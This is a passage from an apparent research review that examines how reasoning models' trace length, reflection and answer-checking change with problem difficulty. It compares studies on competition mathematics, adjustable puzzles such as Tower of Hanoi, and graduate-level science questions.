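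In absolute terms, only the reasoning models' token counts seem to change much with difficulty. But GPT-4o averaged 328 tokens on this set, so an increase of even 100 or 200 tokens would be proportionally large. Reasoning models clearly use many more tokens, with o4-mini producing 24,600 on one chess problem. In that example, Yuan and colleagues also saw models go back over the same line of reasoning as many as seven times, so some of the extra length was repetition.

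Su and colleagues found that both small models wrote longer responses to harder MATH questions, even among questions they always answered correctly. They compared questions that both models got right in all ten responses with questions that only one model did. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models always solved and 2,833 on those that only it always solved. All its responses in both groups were correct, so wrong attempts can't account for the increase. The distilled model showed a smaller increase on MATH, from 2,323 to 3,126 tokens, and no significant difference on GSM8K.

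Among hard questions, responses did not keep getting longer as difficulty increased. Both models wrote the most on MATH questions that the distilled model always failed but DeepScaleR solved at least once: 6,646 tokens for DeepScaleR and 7,387 for the distilled model. They wrote less on questions that both always failed, at 5,846 and 6,500 tokens respectively. Su and colleagues suggest that the models either did not recognise how hard these questions were or lacked the knowledge to attempt them properly.

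More mundane explanations are also possible. A question with an error in its answer key would have a pass rate of zero even if the model answered it quickly and correctly, which would fit their observation that trace lengths varied widely on questions with a pass rate of zero. Also, with an average of 7,387 tokens, many traces must have reached or come close to the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. A higher limit could substantially change the differences among the hardest questions.

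### Puzzles of adjustable size

In all of these studies, easy and hard questions differ in subject and wording as well as difficulty. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, avoided this by using four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
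- Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for N = 4.
- River Crossing: take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 moves.
- Blocks World: rearrange N blocks from one set of stacks into another. The number of moves grows roughly in line with N.

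The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and two settings of o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each problem size, and a simulator checked every move of the answer.

At first, reasoning length rose with puzzle size while accuracy gradually fell. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, reasoning length began to fall as the puzzles grew, even though most attempts had used far less than the budget. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this drop as a sign of a basic limit on how far these models can extend their reasoning.

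On the smallest puzzles, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then wasted effort exploring wrong ones. In one trace, it solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went through the same solution six more times. It continued even after writing that it was "overthinking this".

### The dispute over the puzzles

The paper drew heavy criticism, much of it about whether the models had really failed. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot get across with a boat that holds three people. The experiment scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

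Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi required too much output. The first version of the comment assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves after each move, which would exhaust the 64,000-token limit at about six or seven disks. Readers objected that on large puzzles models write only a single final list. At about 10 tokens per move, that list takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for twelve, and exceeds 64,000 only at thirteen. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit.

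The revised argument was that the models chose to stop. One model's output included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the test had too few trials to give reliable rates. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can reproduce the program from memory even if it can't carry out hundreds of moves in order.

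In an expanded version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. They kept their main conclusion because the models mostly failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. In addition, on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that was only shortening its answer would not have made an illegal move at that point.

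The accumulation of small errors may still explain much of the loss of accuracy. Lawsen calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues replied with a test in which DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most likely next token. It failed completely at eight disks, whereas it solved 18.2% of attempts with the usual random sampling. This shows that random sampling didn't cause the failures, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still make occasional mistakes that add up. The early failures on River Crossing are better evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because they occur within so few moves that errors have little chance to accumulate.

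The arguments in this dispute explain the drop in accuracy better than the drop in length. Accumulated errors would make long answers wrong but would not shorten the reasoning. Reasoning could become shorter if a model chooses to abbreviate or, for the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues later removed, recognises that there is no solution. Their filtering may also have lowered the average length for the largest puzzles. They kept only responses in the requested format, which presumably excluded attempts that used all 64,000 tokens without reaching a final list. This effect is probably small if, as they report, most attempts stayed well below the budget.

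A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro removed some of these problems. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still began failing at around eight disks, and its average tokens per request rose with size and then dropped, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. However, a run that goes wrong early contributes only its first few requests to the average, which could explain part of the drop.

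The drop disappeared when two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together. They struggled from as few as four disks but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. River Crossing was another exception. When tested only on solvable puzzles, the model used the most tokens on four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, which were also the puzzles it failed most often. With a boat that holds four, it reliably took 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves, using relatively few tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that a puzzle is hard when few sequences of moves solve it, whatever its size. In River Crossing, trace length followed difficulty rather than size.

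Familiarity may also affect trace length. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. An experiment with mazes tests this link more directly.

### Newer models

Measurements published in 2026 show both the rise and the later fall, though in different tests. The rise is clearest in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026), which studied tasks such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, or whether a path connects two points in a network. The paper assumes that a model can carry only a fixed amount of information about its input into each new token, and proves from this that the number of reasoning tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the size of the input, whatever method the model uses.

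The proof applies to a simplified mathematical model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as the proof predicts. Its reasoning grew roughly linearly with input size, and its accuracy dropped substantially when Tomlinson and colleagues gave it too few tokens. Much of the added length was therefore necessary, even for a model that never checked anything. Without the tight limit, GPT-5.2 remained almost perfectly accurate, so the experiment didn't reach the point of failure where the older models began to write less.

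A larger input requires more reasoning only when the answer depends on most of it. For a task in which each item points to the next, Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the required reasoning grows with the number of links to follow, regardless of the length of the full list. This fits the definition of difficulty as the number of steps in a solution.

Models of the same generation also differ in how much more they write on harder problems. *PotARCin* (2026) compares token use on two collections of abstract reasoning tasks, ARC-AGI-1 and P-ARC. Claude Opus 4.6 used about as many tokens as GPT and Gemini models on ARC-AGI-1 but roughly twice as many on P-ARC. The collections may differ in more than difficulty, but all the models attempted the same two collections, so the gap must come from the models themselves, perhaps from how their developers trained them to adjust their length.

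Some models write less as research mathematics problems get harder. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers a program can check. People have already solved the Level 0 problems. Levels 1 to 3 are open problems, ranging from those that known techniques would probably solve to those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote less as the level rose, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro on its failed attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote more at first and then less.

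GPT-5.4 Pro also found three new results on these problems, so at least some of them were within its reach. The rise and fall in its reasoning length would fit the pattern in the two small models, which wrote most on questions near the limit of what one of them could solve. Even the lower levels may have been beyond the other models' limits, since most leading models solved under 10% of the whole set. The evidence is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues assigned the levels by their own judgement, and a problem that looks like a breakthrough to a mathematician isn't necessarily harder for a model than one at the level below.

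## Do models check themselves more on competition mathematics than on easier mathematics?

Reasoning models usually check themselves more in total on competition problems than on easier ones, but checking makes up a smaller share of what they write. Three studies published in 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other because they measured different quantities. They tested open-weight models, mostly released in 2025. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, counted reflective expressions and found up to 60 times as many per response on AIME as on MATH. Kang and colleagues counted candidate answers and, in most models, found fewer on AIME. Long and colleagues labelled every step and found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH500, the easiest of their four benchmarks.

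All three studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. For this model, Ge and colleagues found 31 times as many reflections on AIME 2024 as on MATH. Kang and colleagues found only a slight rise in candidate answers, from 2.47 on MATH500 to 3.12 on AIME 2025. Long and colleagues found a lower share of reflective steps on AIME than on MATH500.

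### Hundreds of reflections per problem

Ge and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each response they counted 19 expressions, including "wait", "hold on" and "let me double-check". One version of the prompt contained only the question, and another ended with "Let's think step by step". These are the average counts for three of the models:

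| Model | Question only, MATH | Question only, AIME 2024 | "Step by step", MATH | "Step by step", AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 23.5 | 838.2 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| R1-7B | 14.2 | 435.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| R1-32B | 6.9 | 414.2 | 3.0 | 7.8 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt removed about 98% of the reflections on AIME and most of the difference between the two benchmarks. Accuracy on AIME stayed at 3.3% for R1-1.5B and 6.7% for R1-7B, and rose from 10.0% to 13.3% for R1-32B, a gain of one problem out of 30. The hundreds of extra reflections were evidently not helping the models solve the problems.

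The most likely explanation is that models got stuck repeating themselves. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely next token. A model that has written the same passage several times becomes more likely to write it again, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break the loop. A response could run to 32,768 tokens on AIME and AMC, but only 2,048 on GSM8K and two other simple sets. The paper gives no limit for MATH.

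A few responses that get stuck in loops can dominate the average number of reflections. A response that repeats a 25-token passage containing one "wait" until it reaches 32,768 tokens would contain about 1,300 reflections. If 10 of the 30 AIME responses did this and the other 20 contained 10 reflections each, the average would be about 440. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the same loop would produce only about 80.

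Ordinary traces contain far fewer reflective words than the 414.2 reflections that Ge and colleagues report. At the rate that Kou and colleagues found for R1-32B on MATH-500, a response that used all 32,768 tokens would contain "wait" about 106 times, a quarter of that number. Including the other 18 expressions that Ge and colleagues list would raise the count, and the rate may be higher on AIME, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Ge and colleagues also print an abridged AIME solution in which R1-32B reaches the right answer and then returns to it several times. The full reasoning took 1,088 tokens, and the abridged text contains about seven of the listed expressions.

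The models' low accuracy is another sign that they weren't working normally. R1-7B solved 6.7% of AIME 2024 in this experiment, but Kang and colleagues measured 52.1%. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reports 51.5% at a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek's default setting, which adds some randomness to the choice of each token. The gap was also large on GSM8K, at 35.7% against 87.3%. Responses to GSM8K averaged 694 tokens at the default setting, so the 2,048-token limit probably doesn't explain most of that gap.

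The prompt format may have contributed. Four of the five models came from the Qwen family, and their prompts used the labels "Question" and "Answer". The prompts for R1-8B, which came from Llama, used "User" and "Assistant", which are closer to a chat format. R1-8B averaged 59.9 reflections on AIME and solved 36.7% of the problems, while the larger R1-14B averaged 529.0 and solved 6.7%. But even R1-8B reflected far more on AIME than on MATH, where it averaged about two reflections per response, so the rise isn't confined to the models with the most extreme counts.

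The reflection counts on MATH may be too low. When the prompt contained only the question, many responses had fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, which leaves almost no room for reflection. R1-32B solved only 42.3% of MATH with this prompt. The comparison therefore partly reflects how often responses stopped too early.

Ge and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training made the models too sensitive to reflective words. They examined attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token when computing the next one. "Wait" received more attention in R1-8B than in the Llama model DeepSeek made it from. But R1-8B had by far the lowest reflection count of the five models on AIME, so this finding doesn't explain why the other models' counts were so high.

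*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* provides better evidence for a rise. It counted reflective words in responses from R1-1.5B and R1-7B, and the average count increased with the difficulty of the benchmark, so the trend doesn't depend on greedy decoding. However, responses also got longer, with R1-7B averaging 694 tokens on GSM8K, 3,673 on MATH500 and 11,427 on AIME 2025. Wrong answers on AIME also contained more reflective words than right ones, so some of the increase comes from failed attempts.

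The same paper uses the number of reflective words in a response to estimate the problem's difficulty during training. It treats a problem as simple if the response has up to 40 reflective words and as hard if it has more than 80. This rule would classify an easy problem as hard whenever the model got stuck in a loop.

### Fewer candidate answers

Kang and colleagues gave eight models the same 1,318 problems, with 32 attempts at each AIME problem, four at each AMC problem and one at each of the others. These are the average numbers of candidate answers per response:

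| Model | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 5.79 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.47 | 2.96 | 3.76 | 3.50 | 3.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.59 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.94 | 5.77 | 6.10 | 4.27 | 3.72 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.32 | 4.57 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 3.17 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.01 | 3.31 | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
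| Magistral-Small-2506 | 9.32 | 6.19 | 6.23 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 6.34 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 2.96 |

Six of the eight models produced fewer candidate answers on both years of AIME than on MATH500. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems and that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b instead produced slightly more candidates on AIME than on MATH500. They also wrote the least after their first answer on MATH500, at 444 and 386 tokens, while the other six models wrote between about 1,000 and 6,000. A model that barely rechecks its answers to easy problems can't reduce that checking much on harder ones. Marjanović and colleagues observed a similar style in gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family as gpt-oss-20b. Its traces on MATH500 were more concise than DeepSeek-R1's and didn't repeatedly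 return to earlier work.

The number of candidate answers is a crude measure of checking, because restatements count too. A model may restate its answer to an easy problem in one sentence, but work for a thousand tokens on a hard problem before it reaches another answer. The token counts below suggest that this difference is large.

### A larger share of reflective steps

Long and colleagues labelled reflection throughout the trace, including before the first candidate answer. They tested Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. All four models had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH500, and the paper concludes that the frequency of reflection doesn't reliably follow difficulty.

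Although reflection density was lower on AIME 2025 than on MATH500, the number of reflections per response was almost certainly higher. Qwen3-8B averaged 4,939 tokens per response on MATH500 and 17,133 on AIME 2025, about 3.5 times as many. If 40% of its steps on MATH500 were reflective, and steps were about equally long on both benchmarks, the share on AIME 2025 would have to fall below 12% for the model to make fewer reflections there. Long and colleagues report shares that often approached or exceeded a third across models and benchmarks, so a drop that large is very unlikely.

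The kind of reflection also varied by benchmark. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40–58% of reflective steps, with larger shares on AMC and MATH500 than on AIME. Most of the other reflections were rethinks, so the model devoted a larger share of its reflection to changing its approach on AIME, possibly because its first approach to a competition problem fails more often.

The labelling rule could still explain part of the lower share on AIME, because it excludes checks that the model doesn't announce. If AIME solutions contain more unannounced checks of long calculations than MATH500 solutions do, the rule would miss more checks on AIME.

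### How the count and the share can move in opposite directions

Kang and colleagues also report how many tokens each model wrote before and after its first candidate answer. These figures make it possible to compare the amount of text after the first answer with its share of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the shares are:

MATH500: 2,194 ÷ (2,241 + 2,194) = 49%

AIME 2025: 3,558 ÷ (11,823 + 3,558) = 23%

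The model wrote 1.6 times as much after its first answer on AIME 2025 as on MATH500. But it wrote 5.3 times as much before that answer, so the later part became a much smaller share of the whole. The same calculation for all eight models gives:

| Model | Tokens after first answer, MATH500 | Tokens after first answer, AIME 2025 | Share of trace, MATH500 | Share of trace, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
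| MiMo-7B-RL | 1,868 | 1,910 | 37% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 444 | 991 | 25% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,024 | 1,237 | 35% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,345 | 3,705 | 48% | 23% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 2,309 | 2,568 | 47% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 386 | 1,242 | 27% | 17% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 5,936 | 6,410 | 63% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2,194 | 3,558 | 49% | 23% |

In every model, the number of tokens after the first answer rose and their share fell, and the same is true of AIME 2024. The fall in share is the stronger result because it was large in most models, whereas the increase in tokens ranged from 2% for MiMo-7B-RL to more than 200% for gpt-oss-20b.

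The increase in tokens was also uneven. Five of the eight models wrote the most tokens after their first answer on AMC or OlympiadBench, which are easier than AIME. MiMo-7B-RL, for example, wrote 2,815 tokens after its first answer on OlympiadBench and 1,910 on AIME 2025. The averages combine right and wrong attempts, so they don't show how much of any increase comes from the wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 produced fewer candidate answers on the harder AIME 2025 problems than on MATH500, but it wrote over four times as much for each candidate after the first. It averaged 5.34 further candidates of about 410 tokens each on MATH500, and 1.96 of about 1,800 tokens each on AIME 2025. Some of the AIME text may be new work on the problem rather than checking.

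In one sense, the models still checked their answers to hard problems less thoroughly. For every 100 tokens that DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote before its first answer, it wrote 98 afterward on MATH500 but 30 on AIME 2025. Fully checking a long solution should take more text than checking a short one, but the text after the first answer didn't grow nearly as fast as the solution.

However, the model may have checked more of the solution along the way. The candidate-answer method can't detect checks made before the first answer, and on AIME 2025 the text before that answer makes up 77% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's average trace. If the model verified each intermediate result before moving on, repeating the whole solution at the end would be less useful.

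The change in share can also explain why Long and colleagues found a lower density of reflection on AIME. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. Suppose that reflection makes up 25% of its text before the first answer and 60% afterward, regardless of difficulty. These percentages are invented, but the lengths come from Kang and colleagues:

| | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective tokens before first answer | 25% of 2,522 = 631 | 25% of 12,254 = 3,064 |
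| Reflective tokens after first answer | 60% of 2,345 = 1,407 | 60% of 3,705 = 2,223 |
| All reflective tokens | 2,038 | 5,287 |
| Share of trace | 42% | 33% |

In this example, the amount of reflection rises 2.6-fold on AIME, while its density falls by nine percentage points. The density is no lower on AIME within either stage, before or after the first answer. The overall density falls only because more of the trace comes before the first answer, where reflection is less common. The text after a first answer probably also contains more rechecks than rethinks, which would help explain why rechecks made up a larger share of reflection on the easier sets.

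Longer solutions alone could produce much of the rise in the reflection count. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, split DeepSeek-R1's traces into steps at blank lines. The model averaged 90 steps per problem on MATH and 191 on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. In a sample of 16 traces on AIME 2025 problems, it averaged 342. If the share of steps that were reflection stayed the same, the count on MATH would roughly double on the older AIME problems and nearly quadruple on AIME 2025.

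### Most checks leave the result unchanged

Kang and colleagues compared each candidate answer with the one before it. Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether right or wrong, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. Repeating the previous answer was the most common result in every model and benchmark.

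These percentages partly reflect how often the first answer was right, since a model can't correct an answer that is already correct. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answer was right in 95.2% of responses, so few had an error to fix. Averaged over the five benchmarks, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. So rare corrections can still matter, especially since a response may contain several reflections but need only one correction.

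Long and colleagues examined rechecks of intermediate results and final answers. About 85–95% were confirmatory, on both easier and harder sets. A human annotator's labels support this figure. The annotator classified 482 of the 1,000 reflective steps in the validation sample as rechecks, and 54 of those (11%) as corrective.

A recheck labelled "confirmatory" may still have been necessary. The instructions for GPT-5 included rechecks that missed a real error or introduced a new one in this category, so a model may have had good reason to check but failed to find the mistake. Confirming a correct result can also be useful when the model could not have known beforehand that it was correct.

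The corrective share was much higher in another collection by Long and colleagues, of about 10,000 rechecks from older AIME and AMC problems. GPT-5 classified around 30% of these as necessary, meaning that they found an error or corrected an intermediate result. The researchers discarded unclear cases, which may have raised the share. GPT-5 also judged each recheck together with a fixed amount of surrounding text. This may have raised the share too, because a model often announces a check in one step and finds the error several steps later, which is easier to miss when a judge labels single steps.

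Results from Chen and colleagues are closer to the low estimates. They studied what happened when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ kept checking after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. A newer open-weight model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own work more effectively.

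The models could fix many of the errors when prompted. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off the trace just after that answer, and prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. But the researchers used these prompts only where they already knew the answer was wrong, and a model working alone doesn't have that information. The experiment also doesn't show how often the same prompts would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

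### Repetition also rises with difficulty

More reflection on hard problems may partly consist of models repeating themselves, even without the loops that greedy decoding can cause. Marjanović and colleagues use the word "rumination" for DeepSeek-R1's habit of returning to ideas it has already examined. They measured it by looking for repeated sequences of five words:

rumination rate = repeated five-word sequences ÷ all five-word sequences

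For example, "so the answer is 3 so the answer is 3" contains ten words and six overlapping five-word sequences. The last sequence repeats the first, so the rate is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, if only the second occurrence counts as a repeat.

They also measured the diversity of the vocabulary:

lexical diversity = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) ÷ log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace, p(w) is the share of those words that are w, and the sum runs over all the different words. Diversity is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats a single word. As mathematics problems got harder, DeepSeek-R1's rumination rate rose and its lexical diversity fell. There was also some evidence that the rumination rate was higher in wrong answers than in right ones.

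Length could account for some of this trend. A longer trace gives each sequence more opportunities to appear again, and dividing by the total number of sequences doesn't remove that effect. Longer traces also score lower on diversity, even when they use words in the same proportions. If the formula's numerator is 8 for two such traces, a 1,000-word trace scores 8 ÷ 9.97 = 0.80, while a 16,000-word trace scores 8 ÷ 13.97 = 0.57. Comparing passages of equal length from easy and hard problems would be a better test.

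Repetition is also different from checking. A model that copies the same equation from line to line while simplifying it will have a high rumination rate without checking anything. If it confirms its answer with a different method, it may add very few repeated sequences. Marjanović and colleagues found that, across mathematics and three other kinds of task, DeepSeek-R1's rumination rate did not depend on how long it spent reconsidering its earlier work.

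## Do graduate-level science questions bring more reflection than easier questions?

Models seem to reflect more in total on graduate-level science questions than on simple logic puzzles, but it isn't clear that difficulty is the reason. The largest study compares tasks that also differ in subject, format and probably length. A second study finds about as much backtracking per 1,000 tokens on science questions as on programming problems. Most science benchmarks are multiple-choice, and working through the options can look like reflection.

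### Conversation-like behaviour in 8,262 problems

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems to two open-weight reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. The problems included GPQA, a hard subset of MATH, and BigBench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The paper argues that reasoning models work through a problem as if several people were discussing it. To measure this, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each trace and counted four behaviours:

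- Question and answer: the trace poses a question and later answers it.
- Perspective shift: it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: it disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: it resolves conflicting views.

Conflict is the closest of these to reflection. A perspective shift can mean the model is rethinking its work, or it can be the next idea in a solution that is going well.

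Kim and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways. Gemini rated each problem from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), and a second score gave the number of non-reasoning models, out of four, that answered incorrectly. The two measures agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.53. These are the averages for some of the hardest and easiest tasks:

| Task | Rating (1–7) | Models wrong (0–4) | Questions and answers | Perspective shifts | Conflicts | Reconciliations |
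|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.47 | 2.43 | 6.53 | 7.14 | 6.57 | 2.94 |
| GPQA Extended | 5.46 | 2.23 | 5.81 | 6.60 | 5.73 | 2.69 |
| MATH (Hard), intermediate algebra | 4.80 | 2.62 | 8.12 | 6.18 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| MATH (Hard), geometry | 4.35 | 2.43 | 8.32 | 5.75 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Logical fallacies | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.82 | 3.96 | 2.05 | 1.22 |
| Shuffled objects | 1.67 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
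| Boolean expressions | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Logical deduction | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.84 | 3.12 | 1.48 |

Traces contained about 13 times as many conflicts on GPQA-Diamond as on Boolean expressions, and Kim and colleagues conclude that these behaviours respond to difficulty. However, the number of conflicts follows the difficulty ratings only loosely. Logical deduction has the lowest rating, but it produced more conflicts than logical fallacies, which is rated 4.15.

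The study reports counts by task only for its ten hardest and ten easiest tasks, and none of the easy ones is a science task. It also included MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but that is in neither group. The closest to a fair comparison is between two versions of GPQA, Diamond and Extended. Diamond is a stricter selection of questions from Extended, so subject and format are nearly the same. Diamond was slightly harder for the four non-reasoning models, and all four behaviours were slightly more common on it. But the differences are small compared with the variation between traces, and the two sets share questions.

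Kim and colleagues controlled for trace length when they compared models, but not when they compared tasks. For models, they measured whether a trace showed a behaviour more than once, on the same problem and after adjusting for length. The share of traces that did was higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, by 35 percentage points for questions and answers, 21 for perspective shifts and 19 for reconciliation. For conflicts, the difference was 1 point and not statistically significant, although DeepSeek-R1 averaged about twice as many per trace (3.19 against 1.50). The difference between QwQ-32B and its counterpart was 29 points.

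Length could also explain much of the difference between tasks. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averages about 12,500 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, based on figures from Hassid and colleagues. If it asked and answered questions at a constant rate per token, Boolean traces of about 2,100 tokens would produce the sixfold gap in that behaviour. Under the same assumption, the gap in conflicts would require Boolean traces of about 950 tokens.

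The exact counts are also uncertain. The table of tasks doesn't name the model, though the accompanying text discusses DeepSeek-R1. Across all problems, the paper reports averages of 6.74 questions and answers for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.68 for QwQ-32B. The table fits either average only if the medium-difficulty tasks missing from it average more than nine, which is higher than any task listed.

Gemini may also undercount in long traces. The paper prints one GPQA chemistry trace in short segments, with separate counts for each. The first 19 segments contain 19 perspective shifts and 15 conflicts, far above the GPQA-Diamond averages for whole traces. This trace may be unusual, but if Gemini generally misses more in long traces, the true gap between hard and easy tasks is larger than the table shows.

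In another experiment in the paper, Kim and colleagues changed the amount of conversational behaviour while keeping the problems the same. They identified a pattern of internal activity in R1-Distill-Llama-8B that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and amplified it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four behaviours became more common, even after adjusting for length. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The behaviours therefore seem to go with better reasoning on these puzzles, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model uses them more when a problem is harder.

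### Reflective words per 1,000 tokens

Dividing by length makes science questions look much less distinctive. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model from 2025, on about 20,000 long solutions to mathematics problems. They then searched its traces for three groups of expressions: backtracking ("wait", "actually", "try again"), self-verification ("check", "make sure") and strategy switching ("another approach", "instead"). They did this for GPQA-Diamond and for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These are the rates per 1,000 tokens at the end of training:

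| Behaviour | GPQA-Diamond, right | GPQA-Diamond, wrong | LiveCodeBench, right | LiveCodeBench, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 9.24 | 9.93 | 8.16 | 10.37 |
| Self-verification | 6.09 | 5.30 | 6.74 | 4.01 |
| Strategy switching | 6.49 | 7.96 | 7.30 | 8.61 |

Across right and wrong answers combined, the model used about 9.5 backtracking expressions per 1,000 tokens on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 9.2 on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Traces averaged 9,000 tokens on the science questions and 12,500 on the programming problems, so a typical trace would contain roughly 85 backtracking expressions for a science question and 115 for a programming problem. The programming problems were also harder for this model, which solved 55.1% of them and 63.3% of the science questions.

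Backtracking is the safest of the three comparisons because its word list was the same for both benchmarks. The self-verification and strategy-switching lists had additions for each benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, "eliminate" counted as self-verification and "compare options" as strategy switching. "Rule out" was on both lists, so a model that rejected an answer option could add to both counts.

Neither benchmark is easy. Ren and colleagues also tested the model on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 74.4% with traces of about 4,100 tokens, but they did not report reflective words there. If the model backtracked at the same rate per token on MMLU-Pro as on GPQA-Diamond, its GPQA-Diamond traces would still contain about twice as many backtracking expressions, because they are about twice as long. Other researchers have compared MMLU-Redux with GPQA-Diamond using probes, small classifiers that read information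 from a model's internal activations, to test whether checking changes the answer.

Science questions also produced shorter traces than competition mathematics of similar difficulty. The model solved 66.0% of AIME 2024, close to its score on GPQA-Diamond, but its traces were longer, at 16,900 tokens per problem. Similarly, Hassid and colleagues counted fewer backtracking expressions per attempt on GPQA-Diamond than on competition mathematics in all four models.

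The rates varied far more during training than between the two benchmarks. In wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond, backtracking expressions appeared 26.8 times per 1,000 tokens at training step 80, 17.2 times at step 480 and 9.9 times at step 640. Accuracy barely changed between steps 480 and 640 (64.0% and 63.3%), so a few very repetitive traces may have greatly affected the rate at step 480. The similar rates for right and wrong answers at the end of training may be partly a coincidence.

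### What answer options add

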